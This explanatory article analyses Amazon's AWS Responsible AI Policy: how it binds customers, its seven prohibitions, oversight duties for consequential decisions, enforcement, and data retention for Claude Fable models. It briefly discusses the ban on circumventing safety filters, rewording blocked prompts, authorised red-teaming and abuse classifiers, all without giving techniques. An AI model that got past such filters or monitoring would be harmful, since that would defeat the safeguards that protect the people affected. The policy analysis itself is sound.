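# The AWS Responsible AI Policy: Amazon's acceptable-use rules for its AI services

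## What the policy is, how it binds customers and how it has been revised

The AWS Responsible AI Policy is a one-page contract document that sets rules for using the AI services of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It contains seven prohibitions, including bans on deception, unlawful surveillance and sexual imagery made without consent. It also requires customers to assess risks and arrange human oversight when they use AI for decisions that seriously affect people. The rules apply whether the underlying model comes from Amazon or another company. The latest known text was last updated on January 13, 2025 (AWS, 2025).

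AWS rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet, so a business can run a website or analyse its data without owning the machines. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2026 that AWS's revenue had reached a rate of $150 billion a year in the first quarter and that its AI revenue was running at more than $15 billion a year, according to the financial news site Barchart.

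Much of that AI business runs through Amazon Bedrock, the service customers use to access AI models. A customer's software sends a request to Bedrock, which passes it to the model the customer has chosen and returns the output. The customer usually builds this into its own product, such as a bank's chatbot, and the contracts call the people who use that product "end users". Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a submission for the British government's summit that autumn, lists models on Bedrock from Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Stability AI, Cohere and Meta alongside Amazon's own Titan models.

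A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is a provider's statement of what people may and may not do with its product, such as a social media platform, a cloud service or an AI model. For AI, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines the term as a developer's policy on how a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) can or cannot be used. These policies forbid certain types of content and domains of use, and developers give them legal force by writing them into terms of service or copyright licences. To support the policy, developers frequently filter out training data relevant to forbidden requests, and many say they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training on people's judgments of outputs) to make forbidden answers less likely.

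AWS developed only some of the models it sells. Other companies trained Claude and Llama, but AWS controls the customer's account, the traffic through Bedrock and the contract, which gives it a reason to have its own rules. Another reason is that customers do not always choose the model. AWS discloses that its generative AI services may run on several models, including third-party ones, and that it may select whichever best suits the task. A customer may not know whose model answered, but the same AWS rules apply in every case. Amazon also lists publicly reporting the appropriate and inappropriate uses of its models among its commitments to the White House, and publishing a list of forbidden uses partly meets that commitment.

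### The chain of contracts

The contract starts with the AWS Customer Agreement, the general terms for customers who have not negotiated their own. Under the version of June 1, 2026, AWS (2026) treats a customer as bound when it clicks "I Accept" or first uses any service, whichever comes first. The agreement covers payment, liability, suspension and termination. It also incorporates five other documents, which it collectively calls the "Policies": the Acceptable Use Policy, the Privacy Notice, the Site Terms, the Service Terms and the Trademark Guidelines.

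The Responsible AI Policy is not on that list. It binds customers through the Service Terms, which have rules for individual services and an opening part that applies to all of them. In the version of May 11, 2026, Section 1.23, a single sentence in that opening part, makes anyone who uses AWS's AI and machine learning services responsible for complying with "all applicable laws, rules, and regulations, and the AWS Responsible AI Policy" (AWS, 2026).

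The policy binds customers through the AWS Customer Agreement, which they accept by using AWS. The agreement incorporates the Service Terms, and section 1.23 of those terms requires compliance with the policy. A customer that violates the policy therefore breaches both the Service Terms and the agreement, even if no one at the company has read the policy.

The documents also have a partial ranking. The Customer Agreement prevails if it conflicts with any of the five Policies except the Service Terms, which prevail over the agreement. Section 1.23 is therefore in the highest-ranking document. AWS gives the Responsible AI Policy no explicit rank and describes it only as supplementing the Acceptable Use Policy and the Service Terms. This matters little in practice, since a customer can comply with two lists of bans at once.

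The Customer Agreement also makes a company responsible for its end users' compliance with the company's obligations, even though those users never signed the agreement. AWS treats any action that the company permits, assists or facilitates as the company's own. When the company learns that an end user has caused a violation, it must immediately cut off that person's access. If members of the public use the bank's chatbot to write harassing messages, the bank must answer to AWS for the breach.

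These are the standard terms, but the Service Terms allow for an "other agreement" in place of the Customer Agreement, and a large customer may have negotiated unpublished terms. One reported example is Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel valued at $1.2 billion in a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network. The proposal cites an October 2025 investigation which found that the contract forbids AWS to suspend or restrict Israel's use of its technology, even if Israel breaches AWS's terms of service. The contract is not public and the proposal is a campaigning document, so the claim rests on the investigation. If the investigation is right, AWS could not suspend Israel's access to enforce any usage policy.

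### Which services and models the policy covers

The policy applies to the AI and machine learning "Services, features, and functionality (including third-party models)" that AWS provides, and section 1.23 uses the same phrase. In the Customer Agreement, AWS defines "Services" to exclude third-party content, which includes software and data that other companies make available alongside AWS's services. Without the words in brackets, a customer might have argued that Anthropic's or Meta's model was third-party content and that the policy did not cover it. Model providers can also add their own terms, which the Customer Agreement allows.

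The word "features" also matters, because AWS has added generative AI to products that customers do not buy as AI. Section 1.24 of the Service Terms lists services that may contain generative features powered by Bedrock. In the version of August 8, 2025, AWS (2025) named 13. By May 2026 the list had 26, among them a database management tool, a contact-centre product for healthcare, a security agent and Amazon WorkSpaces, which provides virtual desktops. The list is open-ended, since it follows the word "including". A company that signed up for AWS years ago for ordinary computing can become subject to the Responsible AI Policy when an employee types a prompt into a new feature.

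The wording leaves a large area in doubt, because customers can rent plain servers from AWS and run a model with freely downloadable weights on them. On the most natural reading, AWS is then supplying only the servers and not "providing" an AI service, so the Responsible AI Policy would not apply. The Acceptable Use Policy would still apply, because it covers every AWS service.

### What the older policy adds

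AWS last revised its Acceptable Use Policy on July 1, 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and nothing in it mentions AI. In it AWS (2021) forbids customers to use its services, or to help others use them:

- for fraud or anything else that breaks the law;
- in ways that infringe other people's rights;
- to make threats, or to stir up or encourage violence, terrorism or harm of similar gravity;
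- for material or conduct that promotes child sexual abuse or exploitation;
- to compromise the security or working of computers, networks and software, or the security of their users;
- to send spam.

The Responsible AI Policy can be short because these bans also apply to AI services. The clearest example is hacking, which none of the AI policy's seven prohibitions mentions. A customer who uses a model on Bedrock to break into a company's network violates the fifth ban in the 2021 policy. The AI policy's ban on "intentional disinformation or deception" would probably cover a model-written phishing campaign, but the 2021 policy explicitly names both fraud and unsolicited bulk email. The 2021 policy's ban on encouraging terrorism is also broader than the closest ban in the AI policy, which concerns harm to individuals or specific groups. The two lists plainly overlap only on the abuse of children.

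General bans leave some cases unclear. AWS does not say whether writing attack code without deploying it counts as using the service "to violate" security, or how the ban applies to a security researcher who probes a system with its owner's permission. In 2021 these questions mostly concerned what people ran on AWS's servers, but they are more pressing now that a customer can ask a model to write the code.

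The newer policy also relies on the older one for enforcement. AWS reserves the right to investigate violations and enforce the policy "as noted in the AWS Acceptable Use Policy".

### The policy's known history

The earliest known mention of the Responsible AI Policy is in Amazon's October 2023 submission to the British government, where Amazon wrote that the policy "requires customers to provide information about their use of the service upon request". The policy was therefore in force by then. The 2025 text keeps this duty, with customers agreeing to give information about their intended uses and their compliance.

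The policy's date of first publication is unknown. No copy from before January 2025 could be found, so a clause-by-clause comparison is impossible, and it is unclear whether AWS has added, dropped or softened any of the seven prohibitions since 2023. One passage of the 2025 text looks like an addition. It tells customers to comply with laws specific to AI "such as the EU AI Act", which entered into force only in August 2024. The reference could have been written while the act was still a bill, but it was more likely added later.

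Between those two dates, AWS was already asking customers to review the Responsible AI Policy together with the Acceptable Use Policy and the Service Terms for the services they planned to use. The request appears in its documentation for Titan Image Generator, an image model, in a version current as of December 3, 2024.

A copy of the policy saved on July 27, 2026 is still dated January 2025, so the text did not change for at least eighteen months. No later version is known, though Amazon may have revised it since July. Section 1.23 also had the same wording in August 2025 and May 2026.

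### How AWS changes its rules

Under section 10 of the Customer Agreement, AWS may modify the agreement, "including any Policies", by posting a revised version on its website. The new terms take effect on posting, and customers accept them by continuing to use the services. Customers are responsible for checking the site regularly. AWS promises 30 days' notice of a price increase, 90 days' notice of an adverse change to a service level agreement (its commitments on matters such as uptime), and generally 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function of a service, but it makes no such general promise for usage rules. Under consumer and small-business contracts in Australia, however, AWS must give 30 days' notice of a modification that is materially adverse to the customer.

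The Responsible AI Policy is not one of the five documents that the agreement defines as "Policies", and unlike the Acceptable Use Policy, it has no clause on amendment. A customer could therefore argue that section 10 does not cover a new ban that AWS adds only to the policy page. The argument is probably weak, because section 1.23 refers to the policy by name without fixing a version. AWS could also settle the matter at any time by posting a new section 1.23.

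Customers can follow changes to the AWS Customer Agreement more easily than changes to the Responsible AI Policy. AWS keeps a public log of changes to the agreement, *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026), with dated entries going back to 2015. The four entries from the first half of 2026 are mostly administrative, such as which Amazon subsidiary customers in Mexico or Taiwan contract with. The agreement has also linked to its previous version since October 2023. The Responsible AI Policy shows only the date of its last update.

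AWS revises the Service Terms much more often than either. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, captured 26 versions of them between May and October 2026, the latest dated October 13. Its summaries are machine-written and not checked by a person, so they are better evidence that a change took place than of its exact legal effect. Many of the changes are unrelated to AI, such as new rules on reselling reserved computing capacity, but others directly affect who may use AI and how. In May AWS added terms for Claude Platform on AWS, a service built around Anthropic's models, and set governance requirements for Amazon Connect Talent, an AI service for employment decisions. In June it revised its provisions on abuse detection, which ConductAtlas reports now include sending some customers' content to Anthropic with those customers' consent.

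In 2026, AWS made its detailed AI rules in the Service Terms and left the Responsible AI Policy unchanged. The policy's human oversight requirement covers hiring in general terms. The specific conditions for AWS's own hiring product are in the Service Terms, which AWS revised about once a week that summer and autumn, so an employer that read only the policy would miss them.

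## What the policy prohibits and what it requires for consequential decisions

The policy states its seven bans in fewer than 100 words and doesn't define most of their key terms. It is almost as brief about consequential decisions, such as those on credit, jobs and medical treatment. Customers may use AI for these decisions if they take precautions.

### The seven prohibitions

All seven bans begin with the same rule that a customer may not use the AI services for the listed purposes, "or facilitate or allow others to use" them in that way. The Customer Agreement already makes a company answer for its end users, but this wording also makes the company's own part in the misuse a violation. "Facilitate" would cover a business that sells the means, such as an app for cloning voices without permission. "Allow" plainly covers abuse that a company knows about and ignores, but it is unclear whether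 it also covers abuse that the company never looked for. The policy does not expressly require a company to monitor what its users type.

The policy bans "intentional disinformation or deception". A shop whose chatbot invents a refund policy has not broken this rule, because nobody intended to mislead people. Someone who sincerely repeats a false rumour has not broken it either. But a company can break the rule by allowing other people's intentional deception, for example by letting them keep using its writing tool to produce fake reviews. There is no exception for useful deception, such as the fake phishing emails that employers send to train their staff. AWS does not require a chatbot to identify itself as AI, although passing one off as a human could count as deception. The Service Terms also prohibit customers and end users from removing watermarks or similar marks that identify output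 as AI-generated.

The policy prohibits violating other people's privacy rights, "including unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification". It allows surveillance that is lawful and violates no other privacy right, so an employer that has a model read its staff's emails may comply in one country and breach the policy in another. A company that sells tracking software to people who want to spy on their partners would be facilitating a violation even if it never tracked anyone itself. AWS does not specify whose law applies when the customer, the server and the person under surveillance are in different places, or whether "privacy rights" include human rights that local law does not protect.

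These gaps matter in a case that the Guardian reported in November 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, the newspaper cited leaked documents and military sources in reporting that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition of Palestinians. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents do not establish what human review the military applied, or that Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition tool, determined any particular arrest. AWS said it had no visibility into customers' workloads. Israel could argue that its own law authorised the processing, and a critic could reply that identifying people on this scale violates their privacy rights whatever Israeli law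 allows. The 2025 text does not settle the argument. The policy's wording in early 2024 is unknown, and Israel's cloud contract may override the standard terms.

AWS also forbids depicting a person's voice or likeness "without their consent or other appropriate rights", including through unauthorised impersonation and non-consensual sexual imagery. The ban applies even without bad intent or harm, so it covers a flattering fake endorsement. "Other appropriate rights" presumably covers a film studio with a licence to an actor's voice. It might also cover satire of a politician where the law protects satire, but AWS does not explain the phrase. The policy does not ban sexual content as such, and a sexual image of an invented adult depicts no real person. The operator of an app that "undresses" people in photographs would breach the policy by facilitating its users' images, even if the app's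 terms told users to obtain consent.

The ban on harming or abusing minors, which includes grooming and sexual exploitation, has no qualifier, so neither consent nor permissive local law is an excuse. AWS forbids use "for" such harm, which suggests that the harm must be the purpose of the use. A companion chatbot that worsens a lonely teenager's depression might fall outside the ban, at least until the company running it learns of the problem and lets it continue. AWS does not define a minor's age, require age checks or stop customers from serving children. The Service Terms provide for products aimed at children under 13. A customer that builds one with Amazon Lex, a chatbot service, must obtain parental consent where US children's privacy law requires it, and must notify AWS during set-up.

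The ban on harassing people, harming them or encouraging others to harm them is very wide if read literally. A dismissal letter harms the employee who receives it, yet in the same document AWS accepts that customers will use AI in decisions to dismiss people. "Harm" must therefore mean something like wrongful harm, and customers have to work out for themselves what counts. The ban protects only "individuals or specific groups", so it does not clearly cover damage to the environment or to the public at large. AWS does not mention biological or chemical weapons. A person who asks a model for help with a poison in order to kill someone violates this ban, but someone who asks out of curiosity probably does not. If a discussion site lets members use its AI tool to write threats to a journalist, the site also violates the ban because it has allowed the harassment.

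Customers also may not "intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality" or prompt models to act in ways that violate AWS's policies. Changing a setting that AWS offers is not circumvention. AWS's *Responsible use*, part of the guide to Amazon's Nova models, lists customisable moderation settings for two of them. It also recommends that customers whose requests trigger moderation revise their prompts to make undesired output less likely. Rewriting a blocked prompt can therefore be good practice or a violation, depending on whether the customer wants to avoid undesired output or get it past the filter. A company that publishes prompts known to defeat the filters would be facilitating violations by others.

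This rule also covers security teams that attack their own chatbot to find weaknesses, because they intend to get round the filters and the policy has no exception for authorised testing. AWS is unlikely to punish a customer for this, particularly as the policy also requires testing, but the team has to rely on AWS not to enforce the rule.

The weapons ban is the narrowest of the seven. It forbids using the AI services to perform "a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control", so either authorisation or control is enough. A commander who authorised a drone to attack any vehicle in a given area, then left it to choose its targets for hours, would arguably comply. AWS does not require approval of each target or specify who may give it. Many military uses are not clearly a "lethal function", such as analysing intelligence, planning supplies or drawing up a list of targets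 for people to act on. The policy also bans facilitating a prohibited use, so it covers a contractor that supplies the software but never fires the weapon.

The more natural reading of the policy is that AWS tolerates lethal uses with a human in charge, because the words "without human authorization or control" would have no function if the ban on harming individuals already forbade all such uses. Governments have written more detailed rules. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve certain systems before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons that are not meant to operate autonomously in any mode. The AWS policy does not make these distinctions or require any review.

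### The duty on consequential decisions

AWS's definition of consequential decisions includes those that affect "a person's fundamental rights, health, or safety". Its open-ended list of examples includes medical diagnosis, judicial proceedings, access to housing or government benefits, education, hiring and dismissal, and credit. Legal, financial and medical advice also counts, so a chatbot that tells people how to invest their savings is covered even though the user makes the final choice. The policy prohibits none of these uses. A court, for example, could use a model to help decide cases if it took suitable precautions.

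A customer that uses AI for consequential decisions must assess the risks of what it plans to do and reduce them with "appropriate human oversight", testing and other safeguards suited to that use. Because these duties apply to customers that use the services "to make" the decisions, a company might argue that they do not cover a model that only summarises a file for a human decision-maker. For Amazon's own models, the Nova guide uses the broader phrase "customer workflows that produce consequential decisions", which would include the summary.

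The only standard is "appropriate," which AWS does not define. The policy does not specify how accurate a system must be, what kinds of error a customer must test for, or whether a person must review every decision or only a sample. The customer does not have to write down its evaluation, but keeping a record is wise because AWS may ask for information about its compliance. The customer also does not need approval before it starts, and does not have to tell the people affected that AI played a part, explain a decision to them or offer them an appeal.

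Under the policy, "You and your end users" are responsible for all decisions, advice, actions and failures to act that follow from their use of the services. AWS warns that outputs are probabilistic and may be inaccurate, and says customers should evaluate them for their particular use. In practice the burden falls on the customer, because the customer is the party with the contract. The clause divides responsibility between AWS and its customer, but a court or regulator can still decide for itself who is liable to an injured person.

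Customers are also responsible for complying with the law, including AI-specific laws such as the EU AI Act. AWS does not explain which of the act's duties fall on the customer, or commit in the policy to helping the customer meet them. But section 1.23 of the Service Terms also makes customers responsible for complying with applicable law, so a customer whose use of AI breaks a discrimination or data protection law is answerable to AWS as well as to its regulator.

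### An example: a lender that screens loan applications

Suppose a lender sends every loan application to a model on Bedrock, and the model returns a risk score and a recommendation to approve or refuse. AWS lists access to credit among its examples of consequential decisions, so the policy's duty on such decisions applies.

The lender must first consider what could go wrong. The model might misread irregular income, report a missed payment that never happened, or give lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods in a pattern that correlates with race. The lender must then test the system, arrange human oversight and add safeguards that suit those risks. It might compare the model's recommendations with past loans and send every refusal to a loan officer. It must comply with lending, discrimination and privacy law wherever it operates. Under the Service Terms, it must also give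 applicants adequate privacy notices and obtain any consent that AWS's terms or the law require for processing their data.

The lender could leave out all of the following without clearly breaching the policy:

- a written risk assessment;
- AWS's approval, or any notice to AWS before launch;
- a notice telling applicants that a model assessed them;
- reasons for a refusal, or a way to challenge it;
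- human review of every application;
- an outside audit, or published figures on errors and bias.

The law may require some of these. If it does, the lender would also breach its AWS terms by leaving them out. AWS does not require the others.

A lender that tested nothing and let the model reject applicants with no human involvement would plainly violate the policy. A lender with one employee who clicks through hundreds of the model's recommendations an hour is harder to judge, because that is a form of human oversight and the policy gives no test for whether it is appropriate.

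AWS does publish guidance that could help the lender decide what is appropriate. In May 2026 it updated a guide for financial institutions on governance, risk and compliance in adopting AI, according to AWS News Feed's *Introducing the updated AWS User Guide to Governance, Risk and Compliance* (2026). The guide points to AWS tools such as Guardrails, which filters a model's inputs and outputs, and Model Monitor. AWS's *Responsible AI* also promotes a Responsible AI Lens, a set of best practices for designing, developing and operating AI systems.

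Such guidance is not necessarily binding. AWS's *Notices*, a disclaimer attached to some of its guidance, states that the document is for information only and is not part of any customer agreement. Section 1.2 of the Service Terms does require customers to follow technical documentation, including user guides, but the Nova user guide repeats the duty on consequential decisions almost word for word and does not define what counts as adequate. A lender would not breach the policy merely by ignoring the finance guide, though following it would be good evidence of care.

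### More specific rules in the Service Terms

For some uses and products, the AWS Service Terms contain rules that go further than "appropriate human oversight". The wording below comes from the May 11, 2026 version unless a later one is mentioned.

In Section 50.6, AWS states that its AI services "are not intended for use in" hazardous environments or critical systems where they may lead to death, serious injury, or damage to property or the environment. They may support healthcare, but they are not medical devices and are not intended to be used "by themselves" for clinical decisions. For a hospital, this is firmer than the Responsible AI Policy, which lists medical diagnosis as a consequential decision but does not expressly rule out leaving it to the model. Yet "not intended" is weaker than "may not". The section ends by making the customer liable for such uses, so it seems designed mainly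 to protect AWS if a customer goes ahead. AWS was stricter in July 2026, when it prohibited customers from relying on data from one vehicle-related service to determine whether a vehicle is safe, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Connect Talent bias monitoring obligation*.

The police rules are much more detailed. Section 50.8 covers Rekognition's face comparison feature, which estimates how likely it is that two images show the same person. It applies when law enforcement agencies use the feature in criminal investigations:

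- If an identification could lead to action affecting someone's civil liberties, a trained person must decide whether to act, based on their own examination of the evidence.
- The agency must train its staff to operate the system and interpret its results.
- Sustained surveillance of a specific person requires an independent review process, such as obtaining a warrant, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious harm.
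- The agency must publicly disclose how it uses facial recognition and what safeguards it has.

In these rules, AWS specifies who must decide, on what basis, and what the public must be able to find out. The lender's applicants get none of these protections. But the definition of a law enforcement agency covers only government bodies whose primary purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. An army would fall outside that definition, so the rules would not apply to military use of the kind the Guardian reported.

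Section 50.9 goes further, with a moratorium on police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. Amazon announced the moratorium in 2020 in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, and said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass rules. The moratorium now has no end date in the terms. Congress was still debating the subject in September 2026, when lawmakers revived a bill to require explicit congressional authorisation for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

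The moratorium covers only "police departments", while section 50.8 covers all law enforcement agencies. After the US Department of Justice disclosed the FBI's use of Rekognition, an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation. A former employee, Charles Forrest, has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition services to UK police despite the moratorium. Amazon maintains that it has kept its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

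Other Rekognition customers also have duties under AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms*, which apply to all of them and address laws such as Illinois's biometric privacy act. Section 50.4 used to explicitly require customers to obtain any required consent from people who appear in images or videos, but AWS removed those words on May 28, 2026, according to a comparison of versions by ConductAtlas. The practical effect is probably small, because the general duty in section 1.11 to obtain necessary consents from identifiable individuals was not among the changes.

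The hiring rules come closest to what a stricter duty on consequential decisions might look like. They apply to Amazon Connect Talent, which interviews job applicants by voice, gives them assessments and scores them, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026). The service "is not intended to serve as the sole basis for employment decisions". Employers must review all output data before using it in a decision. They must monitor the output for signs of bias, correct any bias they find, and keep any bias audit records the law requires. They must also set up any legally required process for applicants to ask about the AI's role, correct their data or appeal.

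Several of these duties depend on what the law already requires, but the duties to review the output and watch for bias do not. An employer that builds its own interviewing tool from a Bedrock model does not have to follow the Connect Talent terms, even if its tool does the same job. It has only the general duty to arrange appropriate oversight and testing. Section 50, the main AI part of the Service Terms, contains no similar rules for lending.

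Connect Talent was also still a preview in May 2026. Under AWS's general terms, previews are for evaluation and "should not be used for processing sensitive data" unless AWS tells customers otherwise, but recorded interviews with real applicants could easily contain such data.

These rules appear to have remained in place through AWS's frequent revisions. The Connect Talent terms moved from section 109 to section 40 on May 28 with the same wording, although ConductAtlas's summary describes them as new. The bias-monitoring clause was still in a copy from October 2. ConductAtlas's summaries of versions up to October 13 show no change to the hazardous-use or Rekognition rules, though some of those summaries are incomplete.

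## How AWS detects violations and what it can do about them

AWS finds violations of the Responsible AI Policy mainly through automated checks on Bedrock traffic and through complaints from outsiders. It can then question the customer, remove content, or suspend or close the account. Until 2026 it kept almost no record of what customers asked models to do, but it now keeps some or all of the traffic to certain models for up to 30 days.

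### From a flagged prompt to a suspension

Suppose members of a discussion site use its AI writing tool, which runs on Bedrock, to write threats to a journalist. AWS's classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, may detect the threats first. Amazon told the British government in 2023 that these classifiers examined both prompts and outputs, and assigned a type of harm and a level of confidence. AWS could block a request on that basis. It also used the scores to look for recurring behaviour, so a hundred threats from one account would stand out more than a single one. The checks cover the model provider's rules as well as AWS's, so a customer's prompt can be flagged even if AWS's own policy allows it.

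The journalist could also complain to AWS, whose Trust & Safety team investigates outside reports. The British government asked companies what their response times were and how they measured whether their monitoring worked. Amazon described its "triage and escalation processes" but answered neither question.

AWS usually follows up by email. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may write to the address on a customer's AWS account to ask about its use of Bedrock and its compliance with the rules, and it may suspend a customer that does not reply. A company could therefore lose access if that address belongs to a former employee. Under section 1.3 of the Service Terms, AWS can also reasonably request materials related to the customer's content, including copies of the customer's own applications, to verify compliance.

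Amazon named four factors in 2023 that it takes into account before suspending access to Bedrock:

- how severe the violation is;
- whether the activity recurs;
- whether the customer cooperates;
- whether the customer has mechanisms to prevent misuse.

The last factor would probably matter most to the discussion site, which did not write the threats. If it had banned the members responsible and added a filter, it would have a much better case than a site that had ignored complaints. But Amazon did not explain how it weighs the factors, and it listed them in a government submission rather than in the contract, so a customer could not easily hold AWS to them.

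### Removal, suspension and termination

Under Section 1.4 of the Service Terms, AWS notifies a customer if it reasonably believes that their content breaks the law, infringes someone's rights or violates a material term of the agreement. It may also ask the customer to remove the content. If the customer does nothing within two business days, AWS may remove or disable the content itself, or suspend the services if it cannot do that.

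AWS can skip the notice if the content is illegal or may disrupt or threaten its services, or if the law or a government order calls for removal. It must tell the customer promptly afterwards, unless the law forbids it. The two-day rule suits stored material, such as a folder of deepfake videos. It is less useful against the threats, because the model has already written them and the members may already have sent them.

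The suspension clause in the Customer Agreement fits that case better. Under section 4.1, AWS may suspend some or all services immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer or an end user is in material breach. It may also do so if their use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. The liability ground is very broad. Because the clause covers some or all services, AWS could cut off one model, all of Bedrock, or the servers and databases that run the customer's whole site. The customer still owes any fees that AWS bills for the suspension period.

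The two clauses could conflict. A customer with objectionable files could point out that the Service Terms prevail over the Customer Agreement, and claim its two days to remove them. AWS could reply that section 1.4 covers the removal of content, while section 4.1 covers what the customer does with the service.

If the problem cannot be fixed, or the customer has not fixed it within 30 days of the suspension, AWS may terminate the agreement immediately. AWS normally promises not to delete a departing customer's data for 30 days, but not when it terminates for cause. AWS can also drop a customer without proving a violation, because it may end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice.

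A violation can be expensive even if AWS does not suspend the customer. The customer must defend and compensate AWS, as far as the law allows, when third parties bring claims over the customer's breach or its end users' conduct. If the journalist sued AWS over the threats, the discussion site would have to cover AWS's losses.

### Losing the copyright indemnity

AWS promises to defend customers against claims that the output of certain AI services infringes someone's intellectual property, and to pay any settlement or adverse final judgment. The agreement's usual cap on damages does not apply to this promise, which could make it very valuable to a company that publishes AI-generated text or images.

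Under section 50.10.2 of the May 2026 terms, AWS owes a customer nothing for a copyright claim if the customer's use of the service breaches the agreement, and violating the Responsible AI Policy is such a breach. The section does not expressly require the breach to be connected to the claim. By contrast, AWS excludes claims over customised models only where the infringement would not have happened without the customisation. AWS could therefore argue that a company that used a model for unlawful surveillance had also lost its protection against a claim over an infringing picture, although a court might read the clause more narrowly.

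A customer also loses the indemnity if it interferes with available filters, fails to switch them on, or disregards AWS's instructions. These conditions go further than the Responsible AI Policy, which forbids deliberately bypassing filters but does not expressly require customers to enable every optional one. Customers must also keep enough records for AWS to judge whether they qualify, so those that choose to have AWS store nothing may need to keep their own logs.

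The threat is limited because the indemnity covers only listed services. In May the list included Amazon's own models and products, but not Claude or Llama used directly through Bedrock. AWS added its DevOps Agent and Security Agent in August, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

### What AWS keeps and who may read it

In 2023 Amazon said that Bedrock did not store prompts or outputs, and that no person reviewed them as part of its classification process. It said it might share classifier statistics with model providers, but only in aggregated and anonymised form. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (November 2025) repeated that Bedrock did not store or review customers' prompts. This was good for privacy but left little evidence when a classifier flagged an account, because AWS apparently had the score but not the text that produced it.

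AWS changed its terms on June 1, 2026. The new section 50.12.2 allows it to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days "for the sole purpose of detecting activity" that violates its own or a model provider's rules, according to ConductAtlas's comparison of the versions. The new terms also explicitly allow AWS to review material that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse before reporting it to the authorities. The storage clause covers Bedrock in general, but AWS's documentation describes much narrower retention in practice.

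A more controversial change came on June 9, when AWS began offering Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required 30 days' data retention and human review. Customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, since the June version of AWS's *Data retention* listed data sharing as the only setting that Fable 5 allowed. AWS warned in its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS withdrew the model three days later at Anthropic's request, following a US export control directive.

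By the time Fable 5.1 arrived in September, AWS had brought the human review in-house. It told customers that Amazon personnel would do the review and that they could use the model without sharing data with Anthropic. On September 2, AWS also removed a sentence about transferring content to Anthropic from the Service Terms, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas (2026). In the late November version of AWS's *Data retention*, the same review applies to Fable 5.2. The old data-sharing setting still exists, but choosing it no longer sends anything to Anthropic.

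AWS's documentation from November 2026 gives these standard rules:

| Models on Bedrock | What AWS keeps | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, except four open-weight ones | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | None mentioned; automated checks only |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS staff may review it |
| Claude models released before Fable 5 | No change from earlier practice; for Opus 4.8, nothing | None for Opus 4.8 |

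Apparent child abuse images are an exception, because AWS may store and review them whichever model the customer uses. AWS is inconsistent about how much Fable traffic its staff may read. The early November version of its abuse detection page, which predates Fable 5.2, allows human review only of traffic that a classifier has flagged. The later retention page allows review of any request.

None of this applies to Claude Platform on AWS, which is separate from Bedrock. Claude Platform customers authorise AWS to send their content to Anthropic, which processes it outside AWS.

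### The privacy objection

Many companies had chosen Bedrock because model providers could not see their data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued in June that AWS had destroyed this advantage. Anthropic would also have access to customers' prompts, so customers would have to revise their data protection agreements and re-examine the legal basis for their processing. Farris also objected that American authorities could demand the data from Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German user who called the requirement a deal breaker, and another who worried that a health organisation's privacy agreement with AWS would not cover Anthropic.

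Farris was just as critical of the launch. Anyone with the right access key could turn on data sharing for a whole account with one command, and security teams had no warning. AWS provided a way to block the setting across an organisation but published the instructions only after the launch. The change also appeared in a different log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing monitoring tools could miss it.

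Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated attackers spread their work across many sessions and accounts. Criminals also use login credentials stolen from companies, which is hard to spot without a record of normal behaviour. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. It also applies the same rules on every cloud. Its page about "Covered Models", its name for the models with extra retention and access rules, states that "these policies follow the model".

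AWS replies that customers remain in control. Bedrock rejects a request to Fable if the customer's settings forbid retention, and turning on review for Fable does not make AWS store traffic to models that do not need it. AWS also published advice on keeping Fable in a separate project, away from sensitive work. This is a fair answer for a company that can do without Fable, but a company that needs the model must accept the conditions or qualify for an exemption.

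Moving the review into AWS dealt with the strongest part of the objection, because Anthropic no longer receives the data. It also simplified the health organisation's problem, since the organisation already has an agreement with the company that holds its records. But a stranger may still read confidential prompts, and the worry about American legal demands remains because AWS is also an American company.

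### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced a compromise on September 1, 2026 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*). Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which AWS (2026) describes as built with Anthropic, eligible customers can keep their prompts and outputs in cloud storage that they control and encrypt with their own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Any warnings go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees do not have to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

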